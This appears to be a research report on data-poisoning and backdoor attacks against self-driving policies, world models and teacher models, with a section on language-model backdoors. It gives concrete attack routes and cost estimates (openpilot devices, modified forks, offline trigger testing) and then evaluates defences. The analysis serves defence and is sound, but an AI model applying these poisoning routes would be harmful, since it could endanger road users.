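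The trigger in Souly and colleagues' experiments was also the same string every time, while a roadside object looks slightly different each time, so the attacker may need many more examples. *CIS-BA* (2025), an attack on object detectors, used a person holding an umbrella overhead as its trigger, and its success rate levelled off only once the poisoning rate passed 0.9%. Even triggers added digitally to images can fail at very low poisoning rates. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), three image backdoors failed completely at a rate of 0.1%, although backdoors did work at 1%. Neither result separates the effect of the share of poisoned data from the effect of the number of poisoned samples.

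Many driving policies also output continuous values, so a backdoor can partly succeed. Suppose the poisoned clips teach a path 3 metres to the left, but the policy learns the link between the trigger and that path only weakly and gives the path a weight of 10%. A policy that averages the possible paths would move 0.3 metres and probably stay in its lane. A policy that picks one path from a list, or generates one at random, could still make the full swerve some of the time. The robot arm also showed a partial effect with one poisoned episode, when it still moved roughly as it should but usually failed the task. It headed for the attacker's position only with three poisoned episodes.

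Scenes that resemble the trigger may be the biggest difference. Suppose that in one ordinary clip in 10,000, the driver behaves correctly in a scene the policy can't distinguish from the trigger. If both datasets consist of 20-second clips, the open dataset has about 31 such clips and the 80,000-hour dataset has 1,440. A set of 100 poisoned clips would outnumber them about three to one in the open dataset but be outnumbered about fourteen to one in the 80,000-hour dataset. The share therefore matters for this trigger, even though scenes resembling it are rare. Triggers made from ordinary traffic manoeuvres are especially exposed to this dilution.

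Clean data can also interfere with a backdoor without resembling its trigger, as the conflicting updates in Huang and colleagues' robot-arm experiments showed. With the same number of poisoned examples, a larger dataset would have more clean updates between them.

Finally, poisoned samples affect a model only if they survive data curation. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that about 0.13% of the web pages an attacker targets would carry the poison into a language model's final training set. An attacker would therefore need to target about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents through. That percentage doesn't apply to driving companies, which select their data differently, and their selection could also help an attacker. If a company trains on clips of unusual events ten times as often as on other clips, 100 poisoned clips of unusual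 events have the same weight as 1,000 other poisoned clips.

These differences make a strictly constant number of poisoned samples less likely for driving than for text, but they don't show that an attacker needs a fixed percentage. The value of α may be close to zero for a distinctive object and close to one for a common-looking object or manoeuvre.

### The missing experiment

A search found no driving or robotics study from 2026 that varies dataset size while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed. The open dataset is large enough for such a test. Researchers could train the same policy on random subsets of 17, 170 and 1,727 hours, adding the same 0, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 poisoned clips to each. The clips should come from many places so that the policy can't memorise a few scenes.

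They would have to train every combination in two ways. In one, the policy would make the same number of passes through each dataset, so it would train on poisoned clips equally often at every dataset size. In the other, the number of training steps would stay fixed, so the policy would train on poisoned clips less often as the dataset grew. Without both versions, a weaker backdoor at the largest dataset size could come from either competing clean examples or less exposure to the poison.

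The researchers should also compare a distinctive trigger with one that resembles common objects, repeat each run several times, and measure the car's behaviour in a closed-loop test. They should report the smallest number of clips that reliably changes that behaviour, compared with a clean policy shown the same trigger. If that number stayed near 100 as the dataset grew from 17 hours to 1,727, α would be about zero, and collecting more data would offer little protection. If it rose from 30 to 1,000 over the same range, α would be about 0.76, and an attacker who needed 1,000 clips for the open dataset would need roughly 18,000 for one of 80,000 hours.

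## How driving companies collect and select training data

An attacker has to get poisoned clips into a company's training data, whether the attack needs 250 of them or 18,000. The difficulty depends mainly on who controls the cars that record the data. comma.ai trains on recordings from its customers' cars, Tesla uses customers' cars and its own, and Waymo runs its own fleet. Smaller developers may start from data and models that Nvidia publishes.

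### Customers' cars

comma.ai sells a small device with cameras that the owner mounts on the windscreen and connects to the car's internal network. The device runs openpilot, an open-source program that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. According to the *openpilot Documentation*, openpilot uploads driving data by default, and comma.ai uses it to train better models. The device records video from the road-facing cameras, messages from the car's network, GPS positions and motion-sensor readings. Owners can turn data collection off.

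Anyone with a device and a supported car can contribute driving data to comma.ai, including someone who deliberately drives badly beside a chosen object. Because the software is open, a more skilled attacker could also alter the recording program and upload edited video. The edited images would have to match the steering, speed, position and motion readings for the same minute, and comma.ai's servers might still reject them.

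In March 2025, comma.ai also announced guidelines for accepting recordings from modified versions of openpilot. Hundreds of users of the first of these versions had already contributed data. An attacker who tampered with a modified version's recording code could alter uploads from all its users' cars without buying any devices.

Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice* describes two kinds of camera recording that a car can send to the company. After a serious event such as a collision, the car automatically records a clip of up to 30 seconds, which Tesla links to the vehicle's identification number. The other kind, called Fleet Learning, supplies training data. The owner has to agree to share these clips, which also last up to 30 seconds, and Tesla doesn't link them to the owner or the car. According to Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure*, cars collect them only in limited scenarios. An attacker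 who owned a Tesla could choose what to drive past, but Tesla's software would determine which moments the car sent.

### Cars that companies operate or borrow

Some of Tesla's data comes from cars that no customer controls. Its robotaxis also send Fleet Learning clips, according to Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice*. Tesla's *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice* (2023) describes clearly marked, company-owned test cars that gather road data with cameras and other sensors. Waymo also manages the cars in its fleet. An outsider could alter these recordings directly only by breaking into a car, a depot or the company's network, or by recruiting an employee.

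Outsiders can still change what the cars record. Robotaxis drive around the same districts every day, so an object on a busy street could appear in thousands of recordings. But those recordings would all show one place, which would limit what the policy learned from them. The attacker also wouldn't control the driving, because the car drives itself or has a company driver, so they would have to put the object where cars already do what they want the policy to learn, as Patel and colleagues did with billboards beside traffic lights.

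A supplier such as Wayve, which develops driving software for other companies' vehicles and collects data with partners' cars, must also trust those partners. Their drivers, mechanics and computer systems may all have access to recordings before the supplier receives them. But a supplier that records which partner sent each clip can stop using that partner's data if it finds a problem.

Wayve has also invested heavily in synthetic data and world models, according to Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, an interview with its chief executive, Alex Kendall. Synthetic scenes would dilute a partner's poisoned clips, unless the world model that generates the scenes had learned the backdoor from those clips.

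### Building on Nvidia's data and models

A developer without a large fleet can start from Nvidia's Alpamayo models. Nvidia's *LLM Info* (2026), a fact sheet about Alpamayo, reports that the newest version, Alpamayo 2 Super, was trained on roughly 115,000 hours of driving video, up from 80,000 for the earlier versions. Nvidia keeps this data private, so an outsider would have to poison it through whoever collects or labels it.

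Nvidia also publishes a separate driving dataset, which is the basis for the open-dataset estimates in the discussion of poisoning rates. It contains 306,152 clips of 20 seconds from 25 countries, or about 1,700 hours, though Nvidia's developer page lists 1,727 hours. To download it, developers must accept a licence that forbids redistribution. This gives them a reason to distrust any copy from another source, although the licence wouldn't deter a criminal from distributing one.

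The models are easier to copy. Nvidia allows commercial use, modification and redistribution of the weights, and people had downloaded Alpamayo models more than 600,000 times by August 2026. Hugging Face, which hosts the official weights under Nvidia's accounts, also hosts unofficial versions published by other people. Unlike some formats, the file format of the official weights contains no program code, so opening a file can't start a hidden program, but the weights themselves could still contain a backdoor.

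Download counts don't show how many cars use these models. Nvidia expects the first production vehicles with models derived from Alpamayo to arrive around late 2026 or early 2027.

#### One model in several roles

The published Alpamayo models run in data centres and are too large for a car. Developers use them as teachers, training a smaller model to reproduce their outputs. Nvidia's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* also suggests using Alpamayo 2 Super to find interesting scenes, label them with future paths and explanations, and evaluate the smaller model.

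A developer could use the same backdoored teacher model to choose data, label it and check the student trained on it. If the trigger appeared in the developer's clips, the teacher could label those clips with the attacker's path, and a student that followed that path could then pass the check. If the trigger never appeared, the student might not learn the backdoor, as happened with an ordinary backdoor in Jha and colleagues' image experiment.

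The recorded driver also matters less when the student copies the teacher's path, because a deliberate swerve doesn't directly become the training target. An attacker would do better to tamper with the teacher than to drive badly while being recorded.

#### The simulator

Nvidia provides a simulator, AlpaSim, and a reinforcement learning program, AlpaGym, that trains policies inside it. The code is public, so developers can inspect it for the kind of tampering that Rathbun and colleagues demonstrated. But developers can add components written by themselves or others, including renderers, data sources, traffic models and reward functions. A malicious component could give its author some of the control over training that a malicious simulator would.

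AlpaSim can also use scenes that software has reconstructed from real drives. Nvidia publishes more than 1,500 of these scenes. If a developer trained equally on 1,500 scenes, tampering with ten would affect about 0.7% of the practice drives. An attacker would need to tamper with far less material than to poison the same share of 115,000 hours of video, but would have to alter Nvidia's files or persuade the developer to use a different copy.

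### From recording to release

Driving companies check and select recorded clips in several steps before using them to train a policy. Most of these steps are meant to improve the data or protect drivers' privacy, but some could also help an attacker.

#### Identity and upload

A company that knows which car recorded each clip can limit how much it takes from one car and, if it finds a poisoned clip, remove everything else from that car. Tesla's privacy rules make this difficult for Fleet Learning clips. In an earlier message to owners, quoted by Electrek, Tesla promised that it couldn't search its system for clips from a specific car. If engineers found one staged clip, they would have to search for the others by content, such as the same object.

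Tesla's fleet produces far more driving data than the company can use, so Tesla selects the most valuable samples. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI software, said in October 2025 that the fleet generates the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, according to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*.

A Tesla patent application describes how data selection can begin in the car. A neural network processes the sensor data, and a small classifier scores the scene from the network's intermediate results. The score helps determine whether the car sends the recording, according to the abstract, which Electrek reproduced. In *How Tesla Continuously and Automatically Improves Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability*, codecompass00 quotes Andrej Karpathy, Tesla's former AI director, on the aim of catching rare scenarios, where a network typically struggles.

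This kind of selection could favour a staged scene. Elon Musk wrote in 2024 that only about one mile in 10,000 driven with Tesla's self-driving software was useful for training, as Visconti reported in *Very little of Tesla FSD distance driven is actually useful for training*. If a car sent one ordinary 30-second clip in every 10,000, an attacker would need about 21,000 hours of driving to get 250 clips through. If the attacker staged something the classifier was trained to detect, the car might send a clip on every pass. However, the attacker would have to guess what Tesla was looking for, and an engineer might also notice a strange scene.

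#### Filtering

Automatic filters reject data that would make a model worse, which may or may not include poison. *openpilot 0.10*, a set of comma.ai release notes from 2025, describes a filter that let the model learn from only 22% of low-speed frames when training it to detect the car ahead. comma.ai changed the rules to improve detection of stopped cars, which raised the share to 48%. The change would also have made a poisoned low-speed clip aimed at this output more than twice as likely to get through.

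An early comma.ai scheme rewarded drivers for useful data, using criteria that a filter might also check. A minute of driving qualified only if the car moved more than 100 metres in that minute and in each of the minutes before and after it. The scheme excluded the first and last two minutes of each drive and any minute with a crash. These rules would have removed a clip of a car waiting beside a trigger, but not a clip of a car passing the trigger and changing lanes smoothly.

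A filter to catch staged driving would need to look for different signs, such as many similar manoeuvres near one object or by one car. Tesla would find it harder to check for repeated manoeuvres by one car because it doesn't link its Fleet Learning clips to individual cars.

#### Labelling

Outside annotation companies mostly label the objects in a recording, as in nuScenes, and don't normally change the recorded steering. comma.ai has published 10,000 driving images in which public contributors labelled areas of each one.

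Companies don't send all their data to outsiders. Tesla's notice for its marked test cars rules out sharing the cars' sensor data with third-party service providers. Comma.ai trains its world model on unlabeled video.

Human labelling can also stop an attack, because an annotator may notice an odd object that appears repeatedly. Automated labelling removes some of these chances to notice it. Nvidia's labelling program can produce driving decisions and written explanations from raw clips without a human annotator. It calculates the decisions from the car's path, picks important moments and uses a vision-language model to explain them. Developers can choose which vision-language model to use, so that model's supplier gains some of the influence an annotator would have had.

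Checking every label by hand would take a lot of labor. Alpamayo 2 Super's training data includes about 3.7 million written explanations. Reviewing them at one minute each would take one person nearly 62,000 hours, or about 31 years of full-time work.

#### Sampling

After filtering, the developer decides how often each kind of clip appears in training. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found that adding rare scenarios improved driving models more than adding randomly chosen ones. Developers therefore have good reason to show a model unusual clips more often, and those clips could include an attacker's.

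Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe a more systematic method from researchers at Nvidia and two universities. It works in three steps:

1. Divide the available data into groups of similar driving situations.
2. Estimate how adding data from each group would improve the model's scores on a set of driving rules.
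3. Repeatedly add data from the group that promises the greatest improvement.

The method outperformed other ways of selecting data while using up to 80% less of it. Such selection could remove poisoned clips or concentrate them. If 100 clips in a collection of one million are poisoned, their share is 0.01%. After the developer cuts the collection to 200,000 clips, that share rises to 0.05% if the poisoned clips belong to groups that the method keeps whole, or falls to zero if they belong to a group that it ignores.

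The scores measure ordinary driving, so a backdoor that leaves ordinary driving unchanged wouldn't lower them. Poisoned clips could therefore enter the training data with the rest of a useful group. The method would help catch an attacker only if the poisoned clips damaged ordinary driving enough to make their group look unhelpful.

#### Release

Developers test how well a policy drives before releasing it to customers. comma.ai's tests for steering policies include 24 simulated scenes in which the car must settle into a good lane position and 20 in which it must change lanes. An attacker's trigger would appear in these scenes only by chance.

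comma.ai also releases a new model to users who choose to run the latest test version before it reaches everyone else. These users could report strange behaviour, but only if they met the trigger. Meanwhile, the attacker can run the open software on a computer, show it video containing the trigger and see whether its planned path changes. The attacker can then improve the poison for the next release, without having to test the trigger on the road.

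The damage a backdoor can do also depends on what the model controls. In *openpilot 0.10*, the learned policy controlled speed only in an experimental mode. The standard mode used a hand-written rule to follow the car ahead, so a backdoor that called for acceleration would have had much less effect there. A steering backdoor could have worked in either mode.

### Training inside a learned simulator

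comma.ai no longer trains its policy to copy drivers' recorded actions directly. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, describe a policy that learns by driving in generated video. By the time of *openpilot 0.11*, a later set of release notes, both the video and the suggested actions came from a world model trained on 2.5 million minutes of recorded driving. The method works as follows:

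1. comma.ai trains the world model to predict the next camera image and the path that leads from the current position to a given future position.
2. For each practice drive, the program gives the world model two seconds of recorded driving and one second from slightly later in the recording. The gap between them lasts up to seven seconds.
3. The policy drives through the gap. The world model generates the images that its cameras would see, including the results of its mistakes.
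4. At every step, the world model also suggests an action that would bring the car to the recorded future position. The policy learns to copy that action.

Let $h_t$ be what the policy has seen and done so far, and $F$ the later second of the recording. The driver's action $a_t$ drops out as the target, and the world model's suggestion $\hat a_t$ replaces it:

$$L\big(a_t,\ \pi_\theta(h_t)\big)\ \longrightarrow\ L\big(\hat a_t(h_t, F),\ \pi_\theta(h_t)\big)$$

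comma.ai didn't adopt this method for security. In the study by Goff and colleagues, a policy trained directly on recorded driving passed only 5 of the 24 lane-position tests, because it had never learned to recover from its own errors. A policy trained in the world model passed all 24.

#### How much of the driver's action remains

The change weakens an attacker's influence without removing it. Suppose an attacker swerves left beside a chosen object and returns to the middle of the lane three seconds later. If the swerve begins and ends inside the gap, the recorded future shows a car driving normally. The world model will then output straight driving unless it has learned to link the object with a swerve. It would learn that link only if there were enough poisoned recordings to affect its predictions, and most of the 2.5 million minutes were ordinary driving.

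If the car is still a metre to the left when the gap ends, the recorded future includes part of the attacker's manoeuvre. The world model will output a path that moves left to reach that position, so practice drives based on the recording can still teach the policy to swerve. The effect of these drives depends on how often the program uses the attacker's recordings. If it chose starting scenes at random from the 2.5 million minutes, 250 poisoned minutes would supply one practice drive in 10,000.

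In Goff and colleagues' design, recorded driving also affects the policy through the network that processes camera images. This network turns the images into a short description of the scene, which a second network uses to choose an action. The first network learns from recordings to predict things such as lane lines, the car ahead and the path the driver took. It then stays fixed while the second network learns in the simulator. If a trigger helped predict the driver's path, the first network could learn to include the trigger in its description.

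The researchers limited this description to roughly 700 bits per image by adding noise during training, to prevent the policy from exploiting flaws in the simulated video. The limit might also remove some details of a trigger, but one bit is enough to indicate whether a trigger is present.

Image size is a more practical obstacle. comma.ai's world model uses images of 256 by 128 pixels. If a camera's view were 60° wide, an A4 sheet 10 metres away would be about 5 pixels wide in such an image, and a 4-metre billboard at 50 metres would be about 18 pixels wide. The world model also compresses the images and generates new ones, so a trigger has to remain recognisable through both steps. Large objects and other cars are more likely to do so than small printed triggers, which may disappear.

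The backdoored world model in *BadDreamer* ran alongside the planner during driving. The world model at comma.ai runs in the data centre, not in the car, so a backdoor in it could reach the driving policy only through the images and suggested actions it generates for training. *BadDreamer* didn't test this route.

Other companies train in similar ways. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a driving model that is first trained by other means and then trained further in a world model. The world model provides rewards instead of actions to copy, so a driver's recorded action has even less direct influence at that stage. An attacker who contributed recordings would have to make the world model predict a safe, well-rewarded outcome for a dangerous action.

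### How many openpilot devices would an attacker need?

comma.ai publishes enough figures for a rough estimate. In July 2025 it described its fleet as having 20,000 users, and the world model in *openpilot 0.11* trained on 2.5 million minutes of video. openpilot stores drives in one-minute segments. If every user contributed equally, each would supply

$$\frac{2{,}500{,}000}{20{,}000} = 125\ \text{segments}$$

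or just over two hours of driving. Dividing the number of poisoned segments by 125 gives the number of devices. comma.ai has also given a figure of more than 10,000 active users, so the last column repeats the calculation with half as many contributors.

| Target | Poisoned segments | Devices, 20,000 users | Devices, 10,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.31%, the rate in Kalra and colleagues' racing game | 57,750 | 462 | 231 |
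| 1% | 25,000 | 200 | 100 |
| 250 segments, if a fixed number is enough | 250 | 2 | 1 |

Buying and running 460 devices would be a large operation, but two people could easily buy and run two. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on whether the share of poisoned samples matters or their number. An attacker who tampered with a modified version of openpilot used by several hundred people might reach the 1% target without buying any devices.

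The estimate counts a whole minute as poisoned, although a car may pass a roadside object in three seconds. At three seconds per segment, an attacker would need about 9,200 of the 20,000 devices to poison 2.31% of all frames.

It also assumes that every segment from the attacker's devices contains poison, which would take a lot of driving. comma.ai's users had driven more than 100 million miles by mid-2025. At an average of 40 miles an hour, that is about 150 million minutes, or 60 times as much as the world model's training data. If comma.ai had chosen its 2.5 million minutes at random from all of it, the attacker would have needed about 15,000 minutes of poisoned driving to get 250 into the training set. That is 250 hours, or about four months for two people each driving an hour a day.

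Some devices upload more data than others, which could help or hinder an attacker. comma.ai's Firehose Mode makes a device upload as much data as it can, so an attacker with one busy device could supply far more than the average device does. A limit on segments per device would remove this advantage. Filtering could remove most of the attacker's staged drives, while a preference for unusual scenes could make them more common in the training data.

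Finally, the 2.5 million minutes were used to train the world model, not the policy directly. None of the three targets comes from an experiment on a policy trained through a world model. The table estimates how many devices an attacker would need to reach each amount of poisoned data, but it does not show whether the car would then respond to the trigger.

### Have real attackers done this?

*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) looked for incidents and found no reported poisoning attack of any kind. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) wrote that they knew of no real attack on the huge datasets that developers collect from the web. They suggested that one possible reason was that earlier research had rarely asked how an attacker would get poisoned data into a dataset.

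Carlini and colleagues showed two ways to poison a dataset collected from the web. One is to buy expired domains that an image dataset still links to, which the TrojAI report also describes. They calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or around 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images, although the attacker couldn't change the captions.

The other method targets datasets built by copying sites such as Wikipedia at predictable times. An attacker edits a page just before the copy is made, and the false text stays in the dataset even if a moderator corrects the page minutes later.

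Neither method works directly on a company's private driving recordings or on Nvidia's open clips, because those don't come from websites that outsiders can buy or edit. But the methods show that attackers can gain access to training data cheaply when a dataset's design gives outsiders control of part of it.

Carlini and colleagues proposed a simple defence against the first method. The publisher calculates a short code, called a cryptographic hash, from each original file, and developers check that their downloads produce the same code. Six of the ten datasets in the study adopted their recommended version of this check. A driving company could use hashes to detect changes made after a clip reached its servers, but not a drive that someone staged before uploading it.

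The absence of reported attacks is only weak evidence that none has happened. Investigators might mistake a crash caused by a backdoor for an ordinary software failure, and a company that found poisoned clips could delete them without telling anyone. But there may have been no attacks to report, since most of the driving policies discussed here are recent and the attackers most likely to want a backdoor have had easier ways to cause a crash.

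## What detection, retraining and testing catch

A driving company can defend against a backdoor by cleaning its data, changing how it trains the policy, limiting what the car can do on the road, or finding the backdoor in tests. Researchers developed most published defences for image classifiers and video games, and have tried very few on a driving policy. *BadDreamer*, for example, tests no defence and leaves detection to future work.

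### Checking the data

A provenance check establishes where a clip came from and whether anyone has changed it since. For example, the car can sign each recording with a secret key, so that the training program can reject any file whose signature doesn't match. Like the hashes that Carlini and colleagues proposed, this would expose later edits but not a staged drive. It also wouldn't stop an attacker who breaks into the data logger before it signs the recording, as Burbano and colleagues assume in BADControl, though they still urge developers to audit their data sources. Nobody appears to have measured how much poisoned data such checks would keep out of a driving dataset.

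Outlier filtering removes clips that look unusual or contain contradictory data, such as recorded acceleration while the car is slowing down. The main difficulty is that clean clips far outnumber poisoned ones. If an attacker gets 250 poisoned clips into 80,000 hours of driving, or 14.4 million clips of 20 seconds, a filter that flags 90% of poisoned clips and 1% of clean ones would flag 225 poisoned clips and about 144,000 clean ones. Watching every flagged clip once would take 800 hours, or about five months of full-time work.

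The company could discard everything the filter flagged. That would leave 25 poisoned clips, which might be too few to plant a backdoor. But the discarded clips would include many of the rare scenes that developers most want to keep. A real filter might also perform much worse than this one, since Wang and colleagues' traffic trigger got past two standard detection methods.

Trajectory smoothing keeps the data but makes abrupt movements gentler before the policy learns from them. Chen and colleagues tried it on their attack in which two cars pass the victim together. When the backdoor's target action was sudden braking, smoothing cut the failure rate with the trigger present from 100% to 21%, 24% and 31% on the easy, medium and hard maps. Some of the remaining failures on the hard map were probably unrelated to the backdoor, since even a clean policy failed 18% of the time there.

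When the target action was a left turn, the failure rate stayed at 100% on all three maps despite smoothing. Chen and colleagues suggest that smoothing copes badly with a turn because a turn combines steering and speed. A gentler left turn also still takes the car out of its lane, whereas gentler braking only slows it down. The results cover only runs with the trigger, so they don't show whether smoothing also weakened the policy's genuine emergency manoeuvres.

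### Changing the training

Chen and colleagues also tested a training method called DP-SGD, which limits how much any one example can change the policy. In ordinary training, each example $i$ in a batch of $B$ produces a gradient $g_i$, which gives the direction and size of the change it calls for. DP-SGD shrinks any gradient longer than a limit $C$ and adds random noise to the total:

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac{g_i}{\max(1,\ \lVert g_i\rVert/C)} + \text{noise}\right)$$

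With this method, the car still failed in every triggered run, on every map and with both target actions. Chen and colleagues attribute this to their poisoned data not producing unusually large gradients. The amount of poison probably mattered too. If 10% of the examples in a batch of 256 are poisoned, about 26 of them push the policy the same way, and their combined effect is still strong after each one is limited. The method might work better against a few hundred poisoned clips in a huge dataset, but the study didn't test that.

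#### Tuning a controller to resist poison

Burbano and colleagues had more success with cruise control and lane keeping, where the controller has only a few adjustable settings. Their attack makes the controller amplify disturbances at one frequency. One defence, regularisation, penalises extreme settings during tuning. The table shows how many times larger the car's response is than the disturbance at the worst frequency, converted from the paper's decibel values.

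| Poisoned controller | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, PID | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Cruise control, LQR | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Lane keeping, PID | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Lane keeping, LQR | 1.9 | 1.0 |

These results are best cases because the researchers tried penalties of many strengths and reported whichever gave the lowest amplification. A very strong penalty pushes all the PID settings towards zero, which would protect the controller by stopping it from responding to anything. The LQR controller for cruise control did not improve because the penalty applies to an intermediate step in the tuning, and the final settings can still amplify one frequency sharply.

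For LQR controllers, Burbano and colleagues therefore designed a second defence, which chooses the settings $K$ by solving

$$\min_K\ L(K)\quad \text{subject to}\quad \lVert G\rVert_\infty < \gamma \ \text{ for every alteration up to size } \varepsilon$$

Here $L(K)$ measures how badly the controller performs on the collected data, and $\lVert G\rVert_\infty$ is its largest amplification at any frequency. The engineer assumes that an attacker may have changed each logged value by up to $\varepsilon$, and accepts only settings that would keep the amplification below $\gamma$ for every possible set of changes. The matrix S-lemma, a result from control theory, reduces these infinitely many possibilities to one condition that a computer can check. In simulations with this defence, the attacker could no longer cause a crash.

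The guarantee fails if the attacker makes larger changes than the engineer assumed. It also relies on a linear model of the car, so engineers can't apply it to an end-to-end network with millions of weights.

### Retraining afterwards

A company that suspects a finished policy has a backdoor but does not know the trigger can keep training the policy on clean data and hope that the backdoor fades. This data contains no examples of the trigger, so it does not directly teach the policy to ignore the trigger. The backdoor weakens only as training changes the weights for other reasons.

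Souly and colleagues took a language model that almost always switched from English to German when a trigger appeared, and trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier training. One version of the backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. The researchers compared only three versions and drew no general rule. They also didn't test whether backdoors survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

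Results for game-playing policies were just as uneven. Yu and colleagues retrained backdoored Atari policies as a baseline for their own defence. In Breakout, the average score with the trigger present rose from 33 to 309, compared with 445 without the trigger. In Pong, it rose only from 2.1 to 3.0, and retraining cut the score without the trigger from 16.9 to 7.1.

#### Finding the trigger first

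Some methods try to reconstruct the trigger before retraining. They search for a change to the input that makes the policy lose reward, then train the policy to behave normally when that change is present. Yu and colleagues measured how much of the lost performance a defence restores:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{defended score} - \text{poisoned score}}{\text{clean score} - \text{poisoned score}}$$

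SHINE, the stronger of two reconstruction methods designed for reinforcement learning, fully restored performance after ordinary attacks. Recovery fell to 72% when the attacker kept the false rewards within their normal range, and to 88% when the trigger was a patch that moved over four steps. SHINE took nearly seven hours in total. Chen and colleagues consider such methods unsuitable for their attack because the methods assume the trigger is a fixed patch rather than a manoeuvre by other cars.

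#### When the world model is the problem

Retraining the policy may not help if the backdoor is in the world model it learns from. In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) altered a world model and then trained a new controller inside it, using only clean data. In a simulated walking task, the controller scored 961 normally and 42 when the trigger appeared. A controller trained in an unaltered world model scored 940 with or without the trigger.

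The new controller had never encountered the trigger in training. The altered world model treats any scene with the trigger as one particular ordinary situation and wrongly makes the attacker's chosen action look like the only safe one there, so the controller learns to take that action from clean data.

Moderate training of the world model on clean data preserved normal performance but did not remove the triggered failure. More aggressive training removed it only after substantially damaging ordinary control. The experiments used simulated robots and simple planning tasks, but a company that trained its driving policy in a downloaded world model could face the same problem.

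#### Starting from scratch

Driving companies regularly release new models but rarely publish how often they train one from scratch rather than continue from an earlier version. Training from scratch discards the old weights, which removes a backdoor that came with a downloaded checkpoint unless the developer starts from that checkpoint again.

If the driving data is poisoned, retraining on it will probably bring the backdoor back. Companies add to their collections over time, and the same selection rules will tend to choose the same poisoned clips. A tampered simulator would also plant the backdoor again. Labels from a backdoored teacher model are easy to overlook because they stay in the dataset after the company stops using the teacher. To remove the backdoor for good, the company has to find its source, which requires a record of the clips, labels and software that went into each model.

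### Detecting a backdoor while the car drives

A run-time defence monitors the policy as it operates and intervenes when something looks wrong. An early version removed anything from the input that didn't fit the patterns in clean observations. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, found that this filter removed a white-square trigger from the corner of the Breakout screen but missed a trigger that looked like part of the game, a gap in the wall of tiles.

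One proposed defense monitors the activity of the policy's artificial neurons. It was tested in a small grid world where an agent has to avoid lava, and the trigger was a cross made of ordinary lava squares. The best of several simple classifiers trained on trigger-free runs detected 92% of the runs with the trigger and raised a false alarm in 3% of the others. In a car, the proposal is to hand control to a human when the alarm sounds. At a 3% false-alarm rate per drive, someone who drives three times a day would have to take over unnecessarily about once every eleven days.

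#### BehaviorGuard

BehaviorGuard, which Yu and colleagues published in May 2026, watches the policy's action probabilities. It uses clean runs to calculate the average probability $\mu_k$ of each action and how much that probability usually varies, $\sigma_k$. While the policy is running, it scores each step by how far the current probabilities $p_{t,k}$ are from normal:

$$\text{BDS}_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k\left(\frac{p_{t,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

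This example leaves out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a policy accelerates with an average probability of 0.7 and brakes with an average probability of 0.3, and each probability usually varies by 0.1. If the probability of accelerating rises to 0.75, the score is 0.25. At 0.95, the score is 6.25.

BehaviorGuard counts a step as abnormal if its score is higher than 95% of the scores in clean runs. After five abnormal steps in a row, it starts replacing the policy's actions, each with a probability of 50%. The replacement is the most common action at the same point in clean runs. The table shows average scores over 1,000 games.

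| Game | No trigger | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 33 | 518 |
| Space Invaders | 722 | 114 | 783 |
| Seaquest | 1,663 | 141 | 1,656 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 2.1 | 18.2 |

The defence also worked against the attacks that SHINE had handled less well. Recovery was complete when rewards stayed in their normal range and 98% when the trigger moved over four steps. The defence took 19 minutes to prepare and added about 18% to the running time. In three competitive games, Yu and colleagues set the alarm to go off in 1% of clean runs, and it detected 88–92% of the runs with a trigger.

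These results would be hard to reproduce in a car. If a run is one trip, a fleet of 10,000 cars making three trips a day would have 300 false alarms daily at the 1% setting. Requiring five abnormal steps would prevent most false alarms if the steps were independent, but neighbouring moments in a drive are very similar. A car in an unusual but harmless situation, such as a narrow street with a parade, could stay above the threshold for minutes.

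The replacement action is a bigger obstacle. BehaviorGuard chooses it by the time since the game began, regardless of the current scene. That can work in an Atari game that starts the same way each time, but what a car usually does 40 seconds into a trip doesn't indicate what it should do at a particular junction. A car would need a separate controller that could stop it safely. The five-step wait also takes half a second if the policy makes ten decisions a second. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the defence may need new calibration when conditions change, and they haven't tested it against attackers who try to keep the score low.

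Detecting an attack has limited value without a good fallback. Riaño and colleagues also found that a detector could flag their trigger but not restore correct behaviour. *AD²* (2026) describes a detector for attacks that disturb an end-to-end model's camera signal. It suggests switching to a backup safe-mode controller, but leaves this to future work.

### Limits that don't depend on detection

Other protections limit or override the car's actions, whether or not anyone suspects a backdoor. Emergency braking stops the car when its sensors detect an obstacle ahead. Fixed limits cap how sharply the policy can steer, accelerate or brake. A human driver can take over. The attack studies mostly left these protections out, so the table relies on judgement about how each one works.

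| What the backdoor does | Emergency braking | Fixed limits | Attentive driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerates towards a car or person | Could prevent or soften the crash | Slow the gain in speed | May have time to brake |
| Swerves out of the lane | Little help | Allow slightly more time | Often has too little time |
| Brakes hard on a clear road | No help | Could make it almost harmless | Can press the accelerator |
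| Carries on towards a rider | Could stop the car | No help | May have time to brake |

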